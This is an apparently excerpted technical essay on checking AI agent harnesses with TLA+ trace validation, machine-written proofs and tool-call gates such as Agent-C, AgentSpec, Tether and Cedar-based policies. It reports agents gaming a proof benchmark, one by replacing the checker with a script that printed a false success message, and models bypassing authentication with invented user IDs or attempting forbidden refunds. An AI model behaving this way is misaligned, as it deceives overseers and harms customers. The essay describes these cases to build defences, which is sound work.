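{"action": "Send",   "sent": 1}
{"action": "Handle", "paid": 1}
{"action": "Send",   "sent": 2}
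{"action": "Handle", "paid": 2}
```

TLC can match the first three lines. The fourth requires a `Handle` step that sets `paid` to 2, but `Handle` in the specification always sets it to 1. No path fits the log, so TLC rejects it. The fault could lie in the program, the specification, the mapping or the logging, and an engineer has to find out which. At MongoDB, Davis turned each log into a very long TLA+ specification with a single possible behavior and used TLC to check whether that behavior satisfied the original specification, which makes trace validation a refinement check on one run.

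The third step often involves more than copying values. Merz shows a Java program that commits a transaction across several machines. The specification keeps a set of the machines that have reported ready, while the program counts the reports. Merz's logging statement therefore adds the sender's name to the set each time a report arrives. If one machine's report arrives twice, the counter goes up by two but the set gains only one name. The program may then commit too early, and TLC would reject the log at that point.

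The log doesn't need to contain every variable, because TLC can work out possible values for the missing ones. This saves a lot of work, but it can hide errors. The refund harness can log its own requests and replies, but the payment service usually belongs to another company. Without the service's records, the log above contains only the two `Send` lines. These are consistent with a single payment, so TLC accepts a run in which the customer was paid twice. In 2020 Davis and colleagues at MongoDB decided against incomplete logs because they feared missing bugs in this way.

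A log that passes shows only that the specification allows that one run. The refund error occurs only when a reply is late. If one reply in 10,000 is late, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 recorded refunds contain no late reply, and then all of them will pass. Recording more runs of the same kind helps slowly, but delaying replies on purpose exposes the error on the first attempt. The TLA+ documentation also describes the value of varied runs. In Microsoft's CCF, about a dozen were enough to expose two significant data-loss issues and other discrepancies.

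### MongoDB's two experiments

In 2020, engineers at the database company MongoDB tried trace validation on one product and test generation on another. Davis reports that the first attempt failed after ten weeks and that the second worked.

For trace validation, Davis and Judah Schvimer chose an existing specification of how MongoDB's servers determine which writes are safe, meaning that a majority of the servers have copied them. They ran about 300 handwritten tests and a randomized one that repeatedly cut and restored network connections. Each test used three servers on one machine, so the engineers could merge the three logs by timestamp without correcting for clock differences. A Python script translated the merged log into TLA+, and TLC rejected the traces every time.

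One reason was that the specification treated a change of leader as a single step, since it was not mainly about elections. In MongoDB, the old leader steps down before the new one steps up. Davis and Schvimer knew about the difference and tried to hide it in the Python script, but that never worked. They concluded too late that they should have made the specification more realistic.

The logging was also harder than the engineers expected. A MongoDB server runs many threads and deliberately avoids a lock that stops them all, so it is hard to record all the variables at the same moment. The engineers needed a month to solve this, and they worried that their changes had made the server too different from the real one. They also couldn't have reused most of the work for the next specification. Davis still thinks trace validation is worthwhile, but would now log network messages, which are easy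 to observe, and fix every discrepancy as soon as it appears.

For the other experiment, Max Hirschhorn worked on software that synchronizes data between phones and a server. If two people change the same list while offline, the phones and the server must resolve the conflict in the same way. The company had recently rewritten the server's version in Go, while the phones still used C++. Hirschhorn translated 21 rules for merging lists, about 1,000 lines of C++, into TLA+ in two weeks. TLC crashed when one person swapped two items and another moved an item, because of an infinite recursion bug that was also in the C++ code.

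Hirschhorn then had TLC export every state for three participants who each make one change to a list of three items. This gave 30,184 states and 4,913 possible runs, and a program turned each run into a C++ test. Together the tests covered every branch of the code, compared with 21% for the handwritten tests and 92% for millions of runs with a fuzzer.

The two experiments differed in more than their method. Hirschhorn's specification followed the code rule by rule, and merging two lists involves no threads or clocks. Hirschhorn wrote the specification after the code, as did the engineer who describes, in *Yet more code conformance checking*, how to validate test runs of programs on the Internet Computer, a blockchain. Davis recommends writing a specification just before the code so that the two have a similar structure, but a close match seems to matter more than which came first.

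### From test runs to production

Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) is software for running replicated services on hardware that protects the data even from the machine's operator. Its engineers got trace validation to work on a production system, partly by switching TLC from breadth-first to depth-first search. Breadth-first search finds the shortest path to an error, but if a log leaves out some values, it considers every way to fill them in on one line before moving to the next. Validating a log requires only one path that fits, so a depth-first search can follow a single guess to the end and go back if it fails. Metadata's *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2025) reports that one trace took under a second to validate this way and an hour with breadth-first search.

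Specialists in formal methods led the first effort, on CCF's consensus protocol. CCF's own engineers then wrote and validated a second specification, of what clients may observe, with little help and in about one engineer-week spread over two weeks. This is encouraging because Davis and Schvimer had expected to start almost from scratch with each new specification, although the CCF engineers could build on a project that had already succeeded.

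Trace validation can find very small bugs. Kuppe's *Validating System Executions with the TLA+ Tools* lists an implementation of the Raft protocol in which a programmer forgot to round up after a division. Raft requires a majority of votes to elect a leader. Half of five is 2.5, which integer division rounds down to 2, so two votes out of five would have been enough, and two servers could have won the same election. Checking the design would never have found this bug, because the design was correct.

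Code and specification can also stop agreeing later. The repository of etcd's Raft library contains a TLA+ model that the library's developers built for trace validation, but Antithesis found in November 2026 that the model was out of date. Parthiban, Nalla and Wat-Kim (2024), engineers at the monitoring company Datadog, had warned about this in *How we use formal modeling, lightweight simulations, and chaos testing*. They point out that a model validates the design rather than the implementation, and that engineers have to keep it up to date.

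Datadog has since built a system called FETCh that continuously compares the behavior of its production systems with TLA+ specifications. Couvrat (2026), in *How we continuously validate formal specifications in production*, reports that it found a subtle bug that conventional testing had missed. Production traffic contains rare timings that a test may never produce. The check will also fail if a programmer changes the code and forgets to update the specification, provided the change affects something the logs record. However, a bug found in production may already have done harm. If an agent pays refunds, checking yesterday's logs can limit the number of wrong payments but cannot prevent the first.

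Datadog proposes a similar arrangement for code that AI agents write. Engineers build automated checks, which may include formal specifications, instead of reading every line. They then use production data to validate the result. If something is wrong, they improve the checks and the agent tries again.

### Two Raft libraries

Raft has had a formal specification and a correctness proof for years. Even so, Lim reports in *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* that the testing company Antithesis found bugs in every implementation it tried. Many libraries change the protocol to make it faster or add features that nobody has verified.

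In November 2026, Antithesis described an attempt to verify the designs that two of these libraries, etcd's and HashiCorp's, actually use. Claude Fable 5.2 read the code and wrote a TLA+ model of each library. People chose which features to include and which scenarios to check, and reviewed the safety properties by hand. One of the two authors is Wayne, who in March had criticized the properties that AI writes.

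The team then alternated between using model checking to look for violations of the properties, using Antithesis's test system to run the real libraries and validate their traces against the models, and having Claude attempt proofs. Each activity exposed bugs in the code or gaps in the models, which the team fixed until the proofs succeeded and every test run conformed to the models. The proofs cover Raft's main safety properties, for example that no term has two leaders. They also cover several extensions, including etcd's method for adding and removing servers, which deliberately differs from the one in the Raft paper.

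Proofs and trace validation catch opposite errors in a model. If the model forbids too much, it is easy to prove safe, but it rejects logs of the real library. If it allows too much, it accepts all the logs but may also allow a violation, which makes the proof fail. In an earlier experiment, Claude was asked to model etcd and largely reproduced the textbook version of Raft. Trace validation would have caught this mistake as soon as the logs showed etcd doing something the textbook doesn't allow.

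The code could still behave in ways that the model forbids and that no test run has shown. The proof covers every run of the model, but only the test runs connect the model to the code. The result applies to the libraries with Antithesis's fixes and workarounds, and only to the features the team modeled. Antithesis sells the test system, but it has published the models and proofs, so others can check them.

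### Proofs about specifications

In 2022, *Specification and Verification with the TLA+ Trifecta* said that finding an inductive invariant takes human ingenuity. Demirbas writes in the post on *TLAPS-Bench* that "almost everyone model checks and almost nobody proves", and that this changed drastically within a year. AI agents can now prove classic protocols such as Paxos so reliably that the benchmark no longer uses those protocols to compare models.

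*TLAPS-Bench* contains 265 properties to prove, from 95 specifications of real systems and protocols. The comparison uses the 70 hardest, from 12 specifications. The agents get no helpful lemmas and may not change the specification. They have three attempts at each property and need only one success. GPT-6.1 Sol proved 31 of the 70, or 44.3%, and GPT-6 Astra proved 30. Sol's attempts cost $329 in total, or about $11 per proved property. At the lowest effort setting, Sol still proved 25 properties for $98.

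Sol and Astra both proved all 15 properties of a protocol that keeps processor caches consistent, including liveness properties. For etcd's version of Raft, Sol proved that each term has only one leader, but not that the system never loses a committed entry. Most failures came from incomplete proofs, in which the agent didn't find a strong enough invariant or didn't connect its lemmas to the property. In another 537 attempts, agents handed the problem to an automatic solver without breaking it into smaller parts.

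A good invariant can save a lot of work. GPT-5.6 Terra tried to prove that ZooKeeper never has two active leaders in one period, but it ran out of its token budget after writing about 13,000 lines of intermediate proof on message queues and synchronization. Astra finished the proof by treating both stored votes and votes still in transit as claims of support for a leader, which let it reuse one argument for most of the protocol's actions.

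No model completed the one refinement problem in the set, which is to show that a cache protocol called Wildfire provides the memory behavior the Alpha processor guarantees to programs. For every value a program reads, the proof has to identify the write it came from and put the operations in an order that the processor's rules allow. The best attempt, by Sol, proved only the case with no reads or writes. This single example suggests that agents find it much harder to construct a refinement than to prove an invariant about one specification. The refund mapping needed only one line because a variable in the harness already contained the answer, but a mapping for Wildfire needs a record of past operations that the protocol's specification doesn't keep.

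The researchers also found 46 problems in the specifications themselves while preparing the tasks. One was in a MongoDB specification that people had already model checked. It allowed a transaction to read through two routers at different points in time, so the transaction might see inconsistent data. The model checker had missed this because the instance it checked had only one router.

Some agents tried to cheat. One assumed a false statement, from which anything can be proved. Another used a lemma without proving it. A third replaced the proof checker with a script that printed "All 214 obligations proved". *TLAPS-Bench* prevents this by making the specification read-only, tracing every lemma that a proof uses, and grading each proof in a fresh environment with the original tools. Anyone who lets an agent prove properties of a harness needs the same precautions, because an agent that can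 edit the specification or the checker can produce a passing result without a proof.

### Proofs about compiled code

All of these proofs concern specifications. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem published proofs about the machine code of programs. They started from fuzz tests in OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for testing open-source software. Claude turned each test into a theorem about *all* inputs up to a certain size and proved it.

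The results cover 239 of these tests in 123 libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) states that they apply to inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. Within these limits, the program ends normally on every input, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, and no amount of testing could cover that many inputs.

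The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. People could not have written this by hand at a reasonable cost. The work also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

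Verifying compiled code removes the need to trust the compiler. But most servers don't use RISC-V processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents an end-to-end proof for a program on x86 processors, which are more complicated and much more common.

Most of the 239 theorems show only that the program does not fail in certain ways, so a library that reads a price of 40 dollars as 400 would still satisfy them. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, conforms to the format's published standard. This stronger result is closer to refinement, and it was possible because somebody had already written down what the code should do.

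The proofs also cover only single-threaded code, as Antithesis points out. The same is true of Google DeepMind's similar system, AlphaProof Code. A library that decodes a file can run from start to finish without interruption, but a harness runs several tool calls at once and waits for replies from other machines. The errors with the shared budget and the repeated refund both came from this overlap.

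The part of a harness that evaluates a guard does fit the restriction. It takes a proposed call and the current record and returns "allow" or "refuse". If programmers write it as a separate function without threads or network access, a proof could show that it always gives the same answer as the guard in the specification. The rest of the harness, which calls that function at the right moment and carries out the result, would still need model checking and trace validation.

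### Errors in the checkers

Trace validation, model checking and proof all depend on programs that may have bugs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a language model makes things up in a proof, because the proof checker will reject an invalid proof, and the checker is a small program that has itself been verified. This is a strong argument for systems with such a checker, but it does not apply to TLC and Apalache, which are large programs that nobody has verified.

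It applies only partly to TLAPS, which passes most of the work to other provers and relies on their answers being correct. *TLAPS-Bench* reports that TLAPS expanded one kind of nested definition incorrectly, which made it necessary to rewrite part of a MongoDB specification to avoid the bug.

Konnov compared TLC and Apalache using the program FuzzTLA. If the two checkers disagree about whether a property holds in a randomly generated specification, at least one is wrong. FuzzTLA then modifies the most interesting specifications and repeats the comparison. It can also rewrite a formula in an equivalent form and check whether the verdict changes, or build a specification from a graph for which the correct answer is already known. The last two methods can find even errors that TLC and Apalache share.

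The project led to 110 findings in five tools, 22 of them wrong verdicts. Of the wrong verdicts, 21 came from TLC and Apalache, and the other came from Manyan, one of several new alternatives to TLC.

One of Apalache's errors involved division. TLA+ rounds down, so −7 divided by 2 is −4, but Apalache simplified some expressions using Java's rules, which round toward zero and give −3. This could affect a specification that divides a negative account balance. Another error involved tables with no entries, such as `refundedBy` in a shop that has no orders yet. There is exactly one such table, the empty one, but in some cases Apalache treated the set of such tables as empty. It therefore discarded possible starting states and could miss violations that began there.

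Konnov expects checkers to matter more as AI tools write more of them, and as programs that combine several tools fail to account for differences between them, such as how they round. Wrongly reporting no error is more dangerous than wrongly reporting one, because there is no counterexample to replay. Running both TLC and Apalache on the same small instance reduces this risk with little extra effort, since a bug in one is often absent from the other.

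## Enforcing the rules at each tool call

Checking logs cannot prevent a wrong refund, so the harness also has to test each call while it is still a proposal. The specification already contains the test, because every action has a guard. For the two-customer shop, a programmer can translate the refund action almost line by line:

```
when the model proposes refund(o):
    begin transaction
        if user = None, or user ≠ owner[o], or refundedBy[o] ≠ None:
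            refuse, and leave the record unchanged
        refundedBy[o] := user
    commit
    pay(o), repeating the request under key o until a reply arrives
```

The gate also refuses any call for which the specification has no action. Many rule languages for agents list forbidden actions instead of allowed ones, so a tool that nobody thought about runs without restriction.

Such a gate is easy to build without any guarantee. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness that separates the model's proposals from their execution and logs what it does, but states that the harness offers no formal safety guarantees. The guarantee has to come from the checked specification, and it applies to the running system only under three conditions.

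**Every effect must pass through the monitor.** *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) discusses a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor enforcing this rule must recognize every way of sending a message, including any "buried deep within the bowels of the target". The program must also be unable to change the monitor's code or variables.

**The gate's record must be true.** In the shop, `user` should come from the login system and the state of a payment from the payment service. If the model supplies these facts, the gate is checking the model's request against the model's own claims. Dantas and colleagues cite measurements on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, in which models got past authentication checks by making up user IDs.

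**Nothing the guard depends on changes between the check and the effect.** The transaction above ensures this for the shop's own record. The gap is longer when the model does the checking, because it may reason for a while between reading a value and acting on it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) proposes fusing the tool that reads and the tool that acts into a single call. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that this, combined with rewritten prompts and a monitor for risky sequences of calls, reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8%. Fusing removes the model's thinking time from the gap, but the steps inside the fused tool still need a transaction.

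### Judging a command by its effects

The guard on a refund can read the order number from the call, but a command such as `python report.py` doesn't show which files the program will read or where it will send them. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a system built mostly at Google DeepMind, therefore runs the command before deciding whether to allow it. It sends all file changes to a disposable layer on top of the real file system, records the program's requests to the operating system, and holds outgoing network traffic at a proxy. It then translates the recording into a few abstract actions, such as reading, copying and uploading, and checks these against the policy. If the policy allows all of them, Tether applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise it discards them.

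Tether's state includes a sensitivity label for every file. Suppose a company's inventory is sensitive and a status report is public. The agent may upload the report. It may then copy the inventory over the report, but this changes the report's label to sensitive, so Tether blocks a repeat of the same upload command. A fixed list of permitted commands would have to allow both uploads or neither.

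Tether cannot track data inside a program. If a script reads one file and later writes another, Tether treats data from the first as having reached the second, which causes some false alarms. On two sets of coding tasks, Tether stopped every in-scope attack and wrongly stopped 2.3% and 5.0% of the harmless runs. Attacks were out of scope if they went through something the tracing cannot follow in detail, such as a database query, or if they broke no data-flow rule. Tether can block the first kind only by refusing such interactions altogether. Network traffic is harder to undo than file changes, because the proxy cannot recall a request it has already forwarded.

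### What a gate can enforce

Schneider considered monitors that watch a program step by step, know nothing about its future, and respond to a violation only by stopping it. Such a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule has these features:

1. It judges each run by itself. This excludes secrecy rules that compare one run with another.
2. If a partial run breaks it, every continuation does too. The program might end at that point, so the monitor cannot let a violation pass in the hope that later steps will repair it.
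3. Every run that breaks it does so after finitely many steps, because the monitor has to intervene at some particular step.

Rules with all of these features are safety properties, so monitors of this kind can enforce safety properties and nothing else.

A liveness property might require the agent to eventually pay every refund that a manager has approved. Between the approval and the payment, the run would violate this property if it ended, but one more step, the payment, would satisfy it. If the monitor stops the agent at this point, it rules out every run in which the agent would have paid. If it lets the agent continue, the agent may never pay, and no finite number of steps can prove that it won't.

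A monitor can still narrow the agent's choices. In one of Schneider's examples, once a customer has paid, the seller can only deliver the service or do nothing. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* has a similar rule for a calendar agent, which must email every attendee immediately after changing an event. A monitor can block all other calls until the emails have been sent, but it cannot make the model write them.

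Monitors also can't enforce some safety properties. "The shop pays within a minute of approval" is a safety property, but a monitor can't keep the minute from passing. If the rule allows ten further steps instead of a minute, the monitor can enforce it by stopping the run before the limit is exceeded.

A harness usually refuses the call, tells the model why, and lets the run continue. Schneider found that allowing monitors to do this as well does not enlarge the set of rules they can enforce. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) proves a similar result for tool calls. A gate that never blocks a permitted run can enforce exactly those safety properties whose violations it can recognize from its memory and the facts it can look up. Letting the gate replace a forbidden call with a permitted one does not enlarge this set. Ray's example of an unenforceable rule is that a confirmation must eventually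 follow every payment. The gate cannot take back a payment, and if it blocks one, it also blocks the run in which the confirmation would have followed. The harness can avoid the problem by sending the confirmation itself.

### Agent-C's rule language

In τ-bench, a customer named Sofia Li gives an order number and asks to return a camera. The shop's policy requires the agent to identify her first, by email address or by name and postal code. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* reports that under DynaGuard, a guardrail that uses a second language model to judge the agent's behavior, the agent immediately looked up the order and disclosed its details.

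Agent-C, the system that the paper introduces, has a small language for rules of this kind. With shortened names, the email version of the rule is:

```
before( read_order(order = o), True,
        f: find_user(email = any),
        output(f) ≠ "not found"  &&  owner(o) = output(f)  &&  exists(o) )
```

The first line specifies the restricted call and when the rule applies, which here is always. The second specifies the call that must have come earlier and labels it `f`. The last line sets conditions on the two calls. `owner` and `exists` are *state queries*, read-only functions that the tools' developers provide. Agent-C runs them while it checks the proposed call, because the conversation alone may not show who owns the order.

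Other rules use `after`, for instance to require the agent to close every file it opens. `Forall` restricts the arguments of every call to a tool, `Exists` requires that a certain call occurs, and `Seq` requires two calls in a given order. A rule may refer to the outputs of earlier calls but not later ones.

Agent-C translates each rule into logic. With *t* and *t*′ as positions in the trace, the rule above becomes:

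∀*t*: tool(*t*) = read_order ⇒ ∃*t*′ < *t*: tool(*t*′) = find_user ∧ output(*t*′) ≠ "not found" ∧ owner(order(*t*)) = output(*t*′) ∧ exists(order(*t*)).

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the end of the trace, writes the trace as a formula too, and passes everything to an SMT solver:

(the trace, with the proposed call) ∧ (all the rules).

The solver checks whether the trace can continue in at least one way that satisfies all the rules. If it can't, the call has already broken a rule or made a later violation unavoidable. Requiring every continuation to satisfy the rules would be too strict, because almost any run can still break one later.

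In the two-customer shop, a conversation with A might go as follows:

| Proposed call | Earlier calls | Why | Solver's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| read_order(o1) | None | Nobody has been identified | Unsatisfiable: refuse |
| find_user(A's email) | None | The rule doesn't restrict this call | Satisfiable: run it, output A |
| read_order(o1) | find_user, output A | The owner of o1 is A | Satisfiable: run it |
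| read_order(o2) | find_user, output A; read_order(o1) | The owner of o2 is B | Unsatisfiable: refuse |

A few lines of ordinary code could check this rule, because it depends only on past events and all the values are known. The solver is more useful for `after`. When the agent opens a file, the formula remains satisfiable, since the agent could still close it. When the model tries to finish, Agent-C adds an end marker to the trace and runs the solver again. If the file is still open, the run ends with an error status. The paper proves that complete runs obey the rules, but only for runs that end normally. This is consistent with Schneider's result, since Agent-C can detect at the end that the model never closed the file but cannot make it do so.

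Any earlier successful lookup satisfies the identification rule. If customer A leaves and customer B continues in the same session, the trace still contains A's lookup, so the rule allows the agent to read A's order to B. τ-bench would not expose this weakness because each conversation has only one customer. A state query for who is logged in now would fix it, and the variable `user` records this in the shop's specification.

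### When a call fails the test

Agent-C's response to a failed test depends on how much access it has to the model. With an open-weight model, it controls the generation directly. The model produces the tool's name and then its arguments, and Agent-C checks their types as it does. If the solver rejects the finished call, Agent-C deletes the text back to the tool's name and has the model continue from there. Commercial providers don't expose the probabilities this requires, so for their models Agent-C discards the whole call and sends the prompt again.

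After a fixed number of failures, Agent-C inserts a call that only records an error message, which the model sees at its next step. The solver has a two-minute time limit. A call runs only if the solver returns "satisfiable", so a timeout blocks the call.

Both methods achieved 100% conformance. With the open model Qwen3-8B, deleting and continuing used up to 54% fewer output tokens than prompting again, and the agent completed 42.1% of the ordinary retail tasks, compared with 36.5% when prompted again. The checks also take time. With the larger Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average, compared with 333 for an unrestricted agent.

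### Results on τ-bench

The tests used 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, in which another language model plays the customer. The researchers added 17 tasks for each domain in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. In one, a customer insists on a refund to PayPal for an order paid by credit card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund, although its prompt contained the rule against it. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the customer to a human.

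In the table below, conformance is the share of runs that break none of the written rules, and harm is the share in which the agent breaks the policy and carries out the forbidden request. Each cell gives the result without Agent-C, then with it.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance, average | 77.4% → 100% | 83.7% → 100% |
| Conformance, ordinary retail | 93.0% → 100% | 91.9% → 100% |
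| Conformance, ordinary airline | 70.0% → 100% | 71.3% → 100% |
| Conformance, hostile retail | 23.5% → 100% | 70.6% → 100% |
| Conformance, hostile airline | 47.1% → 100% | 78.4% → 100% |
| Harm, hostile retail | 29.4% → 0% | 3.9% → 0% |
| Task utility, average | 71.8% → 75.2% | 66.1% → 70.6% |

Both are 2025 models, so these figures are weak evidence of how often a current model breaks rules when nothing restricts it.

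An agent can do more useful work when a gate blocks some of its calls, partly because *utility* counts a task only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. An unrestricted agent that finished the task but skipped the identification got no credit. Agent-C refused the same agent's first call, and the agent could then identify the customer and continue. The published averages are somewhat higher than the results for the two domains suggest. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a plain average over the 165 ordinary tasks gives 66.1% without Agent-C and 69.3% with it, which is still a gain of about three percentage points.

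### AgentSpec's triggers and predicates

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a simpler kind of rule. It has a trigger, one or more conditions to check, and a response:

```
rule @refund_to_owner_only
trigger refund
check   !is_order_owner
enforce stop
end
```

When the agent is about to call `refund`, AgentSpec evaluates the rule's conditions, each a Python function that returns true or false. If all the conditions are true, AgentSpec applies the rule's response, which can be to stop, ask the user, run a predefined action, or have the model examine and correct its own plan. If the model corrects its plan, the new call must also be checked, because otherwise the model's judgment has replaced the rule.

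AgentSpec has no operator for "earlier" or "later". A programmer who wants to require identification before an order lookup has to search the history inside the Python function. Leaving out these operators keeps the rules short and lets them be evaluated in milliseconds but, unlike Agent-C, AgentSpec has no general proof that its rules hold throughout a run.

The Agent-C researchers also wrote the τ-bench policies as AgentSpec rules. On ordinary retail tasks with Qwen3-32B, conformance was 84.1% with AgentSpec, 77.1% with DynaGuard and 37.7% with no restrictions. Utility on these tasks was 37.4% with AgentSpec and 53.3% with Agent-C, but on airline tasks it was 38.7% with AgentSpec and 35.8% with Agent-C. The comparison depends on how well the researchers wrote rules for AgentSpec, a competing system. AgentSpec's Python functions receive the whole history, so better functions might have prevented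 more violations.

In Wang and colleagues' own tests, AgentSpec prevented every hazardous action by a simulated household robot in ten categories. Without it, the robot carried out up to 78.6% of the hazardous tasks in a category. With AgentSpec, the share of safe tasks the robot completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule stops the robot from pouring a liquid onto anything that is not on a list of things that may get wet, so it protects a laptop even if nobody considered laptops when writing the rule. In a separate test on risky code, the researchers checked the 58 programs that the rules had flagged in four of 25 categories and found all of them harmless.

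### What a conformance of 100% means

Agent-C checks every call against the written rules and runs only those that pass. The researchers then examined the recorded trace to see whether the agent had followed those rules. If the solver works and the state queries return the right values, any run that ends normally must score 100%, whichever model is used. Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters also scored 100%. The score is still a useful test of the software, because a lower one would reveal a bug.

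The harm score is more independent evidence because the researchers listed the harmful calls for each hostile task by hand. The score of zero shows that the rules covered what these 34 customers wanted.

A missing or wrong rule doesn't lower conformance. For example, the retail policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. The formula printed in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* accepts the original method or any payment identifier that contains the text "gift_card", without requiring that the card exist or belong to the customer. Unless the refund tool checks this, the agent could send one customer's refund to another customer's gift card and still have perfect conformance.

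The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a set of rules. One human-written rule lets the agent read a customer's details only if an earlier lookup returned that same customer. The model's version, as printed, requires an earlier successful lookup but doesn't check that the customers match, so the agent could look up customer A and then read customer B's details at A's request. The model's rules also scored 100%, on retail tasks whose customers had no forbidden goal.

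The facts in the trace can also be wrong. Some policies require the customer's consent before a change. Agent-C represents this with an extra tool that records the approval, and the agent calls that tool itself. As described, Agent-C does not verify that the customer agreed, so a model that skips the question and records a "yes" satisfies the rule. Other facts have no exact test. Ray gives the example of a rule against emailing personal data to unapproved recipients, where a classifier has to decide whether a text contains personal data. The gate then enforces the rule based on the classifier's output, even when that output is wrong.

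AgentSpec's driving tests show how much the results depend on the rules, even when the same software enforces them. The car obeyed the law in all eight traffic scenarios with rules adapted from earlier research on those scenarios, but in five with rules written by OpenAI's o1.

Running more test conversations is a slow way to find such errors, because an error appears only when someone asks for the wrong gift card. A solver can instead check the rule itself by searching for a refund that the formula accepts but the policy forbids.

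## Proving what a permission policy allows

Such a search needs two formulas, one for what a rule accepts and one for what it should accept. Amazon has run searches like this on cloud permissions since the late 2010s, and in 2026 several companies offered them for policies that restrict agents. The method is simpler than model checking because the solver looks for a single request among all possible requests, rather than a sequence of steps.

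### A boundary and a proposal

Suppose a security team limits an agent to sending GET requests, which normally only read data, to paths under `/v1/` on the host `api.example.com`. Later the agent gets stuck and proposes a new policy that allows GET and POST requests under `/v1/users/`. The proposal exceeds the team's limit because it adds POST requests, which usually create or change something, but a hurried reviewer might take it for a restriction because it covers fewer paths.

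For a request *r* with a host, a method and a path, the two policies are:

- Boundary(*r*): host = api.example.com ∧ method = GET ∧ path starts with /v1/
- Proposal(*r*): host = api.example.com ∧ (method = GET ∨ method = POST) ∧ path starts with /v1/users/

The solver looks for a request that satisfies

Proposal(*r*) ∧ ¬Boundary(*r*).

A request is outside the boundary if the boundary doesn't allow its host, method or path. The proposal allows only the right host, and every path under `/v1/users/` is also under `/v1/`, so only the method can put a request outside the boundary. The solver returns a POST to `/v1/users/7`, though any other path under `/v1/users/` would do.

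If the agent drops POST from its proposal, the result is "unsat", which covers all infinitely many paths. Swapping the two formulas shows what the agent would lose, such as a GET to `/v1/orders/3`. If both searches return "unsat", the two policies allow exactly the same requests, which is useful to check after rewriting a policy.

A few lines of ordinary code could have compared these two policies. The conference talk *Stop Guessing and Start Proving* argued that formal guarantees are probably unnecessary for cloud permissions in general. That is reasonable for policies this simple, but comparing policies rule by rule fails when several rules have to be combined. If the boundary had a second rule that allowed POST under `/v1/users/`, only its two rules together would cover the whole proposal. A program that looked for one covering rule would wrongly reject the proposal, while a solver would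 return "unsat".

People also overlook gaps between conditions. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) introduces a verifier for CEL, a small language for writing conditions. In one example, an engineer assumes that every request uses a port up to 80 or above 1024, and the verifier returns port 81 as a counterexample.

### From cloud storage to agents

| Tool | What it checks | What it takes for granted | Status in late 2026 |
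|---|---|---|---|
| Zelkova (Amazon) | Whether an access policy allows anything outside a given specification | The specification says what the customer wants | In use since the late 2010s |
| Cedar's analysis tools (Amazon) | How policies in the Cedar language behave on all requests | The application supplies true facts about each request | Available |
| Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | Each tool call, before it runs | The policy is right and no call bypasses the check | Launched in late 2025 |
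| OpenShell's policy prover (NVIDIA) | Whether an agent's permissions stay within an operator's boundary | The formulas cover every kind of permission in the policy | Available, in an experimental project |
| Temporal policies in OpenShell | Rules that depend on earlier events | Not yet published | Planned |

Amazon's cloud customers write policies that determine who may do what with their data. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, describes how Zelkova, Amazon's reasoning service, translates these policies into formulas and compares them. This problem is PSPACE-complete, so every known method can take extremely long in the worst case. Typical policies are much easier to compare, and by 2018 Zelkova was regularly handling tens of millions of calls a day.

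Most customers, however, won't write a specification to compare their policy with, so Amazon also built a tool that summarizes a policy as a short list of statements about who has access. A customer can read the list and notice anyone they don't recognize.

Cedar is a newer policy language that Amazon designed with such analysis in mind, as Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cedar*. The boundary from the example looks like this in Cedar:

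```
permit (principal,
        action == Action::"GET",
        resource == Host::"api.example.com")
when { context.path like "/v1/*" };
```

Cedar refuses any request that no `permit` rule covers, and a matching `forbid` rule overrides every `permit`. *Cedar*, a presentation by CNCF, the foundation that hosts the project, describes Cedar's policy analysis as sound, complete and decidable, meaning that it misses no violations, reports no false ones, and in principle always reaches an answer. AWS contrasts such analysis with the usual practice of testing single cases, such as whether Alice can view a certain document.

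Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running agents, uses Cedar rules to control tool calls. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes it as a control layer outside the model, like the gate for the two-customer shop. Because the rules are written in Cedar, a team can also analyze them before they take effect.

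### OpenShell's prover

NVIDIA's OpenShell runs each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and networks. A separate program, the supervisor, checks the agent's outgoing requests. In *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, Watson (2026) argues that permission review does not scale to agents. A long-running agent may keep asking for new permissions, and someone who has approved fifty harmless requests may not read the next one closely. Watson cites Amazon's proofs about cloud policies as previous work.

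A developer of OpenShell known as zredlined, in *feat(policy): spike policy envelope and narrowness checks*, set out how to apply the containment query here. A request has twelve fields, including the program that sends it, the host, the port, the method and the path. Among the planned test cases are several proposals that a reviewer could easily misjudge:

| The boundary allows | The proposal asks for | Expected result |
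|---|---|---|
| GET on any issue of one software project | GET on one particular issue | Within the boundary |
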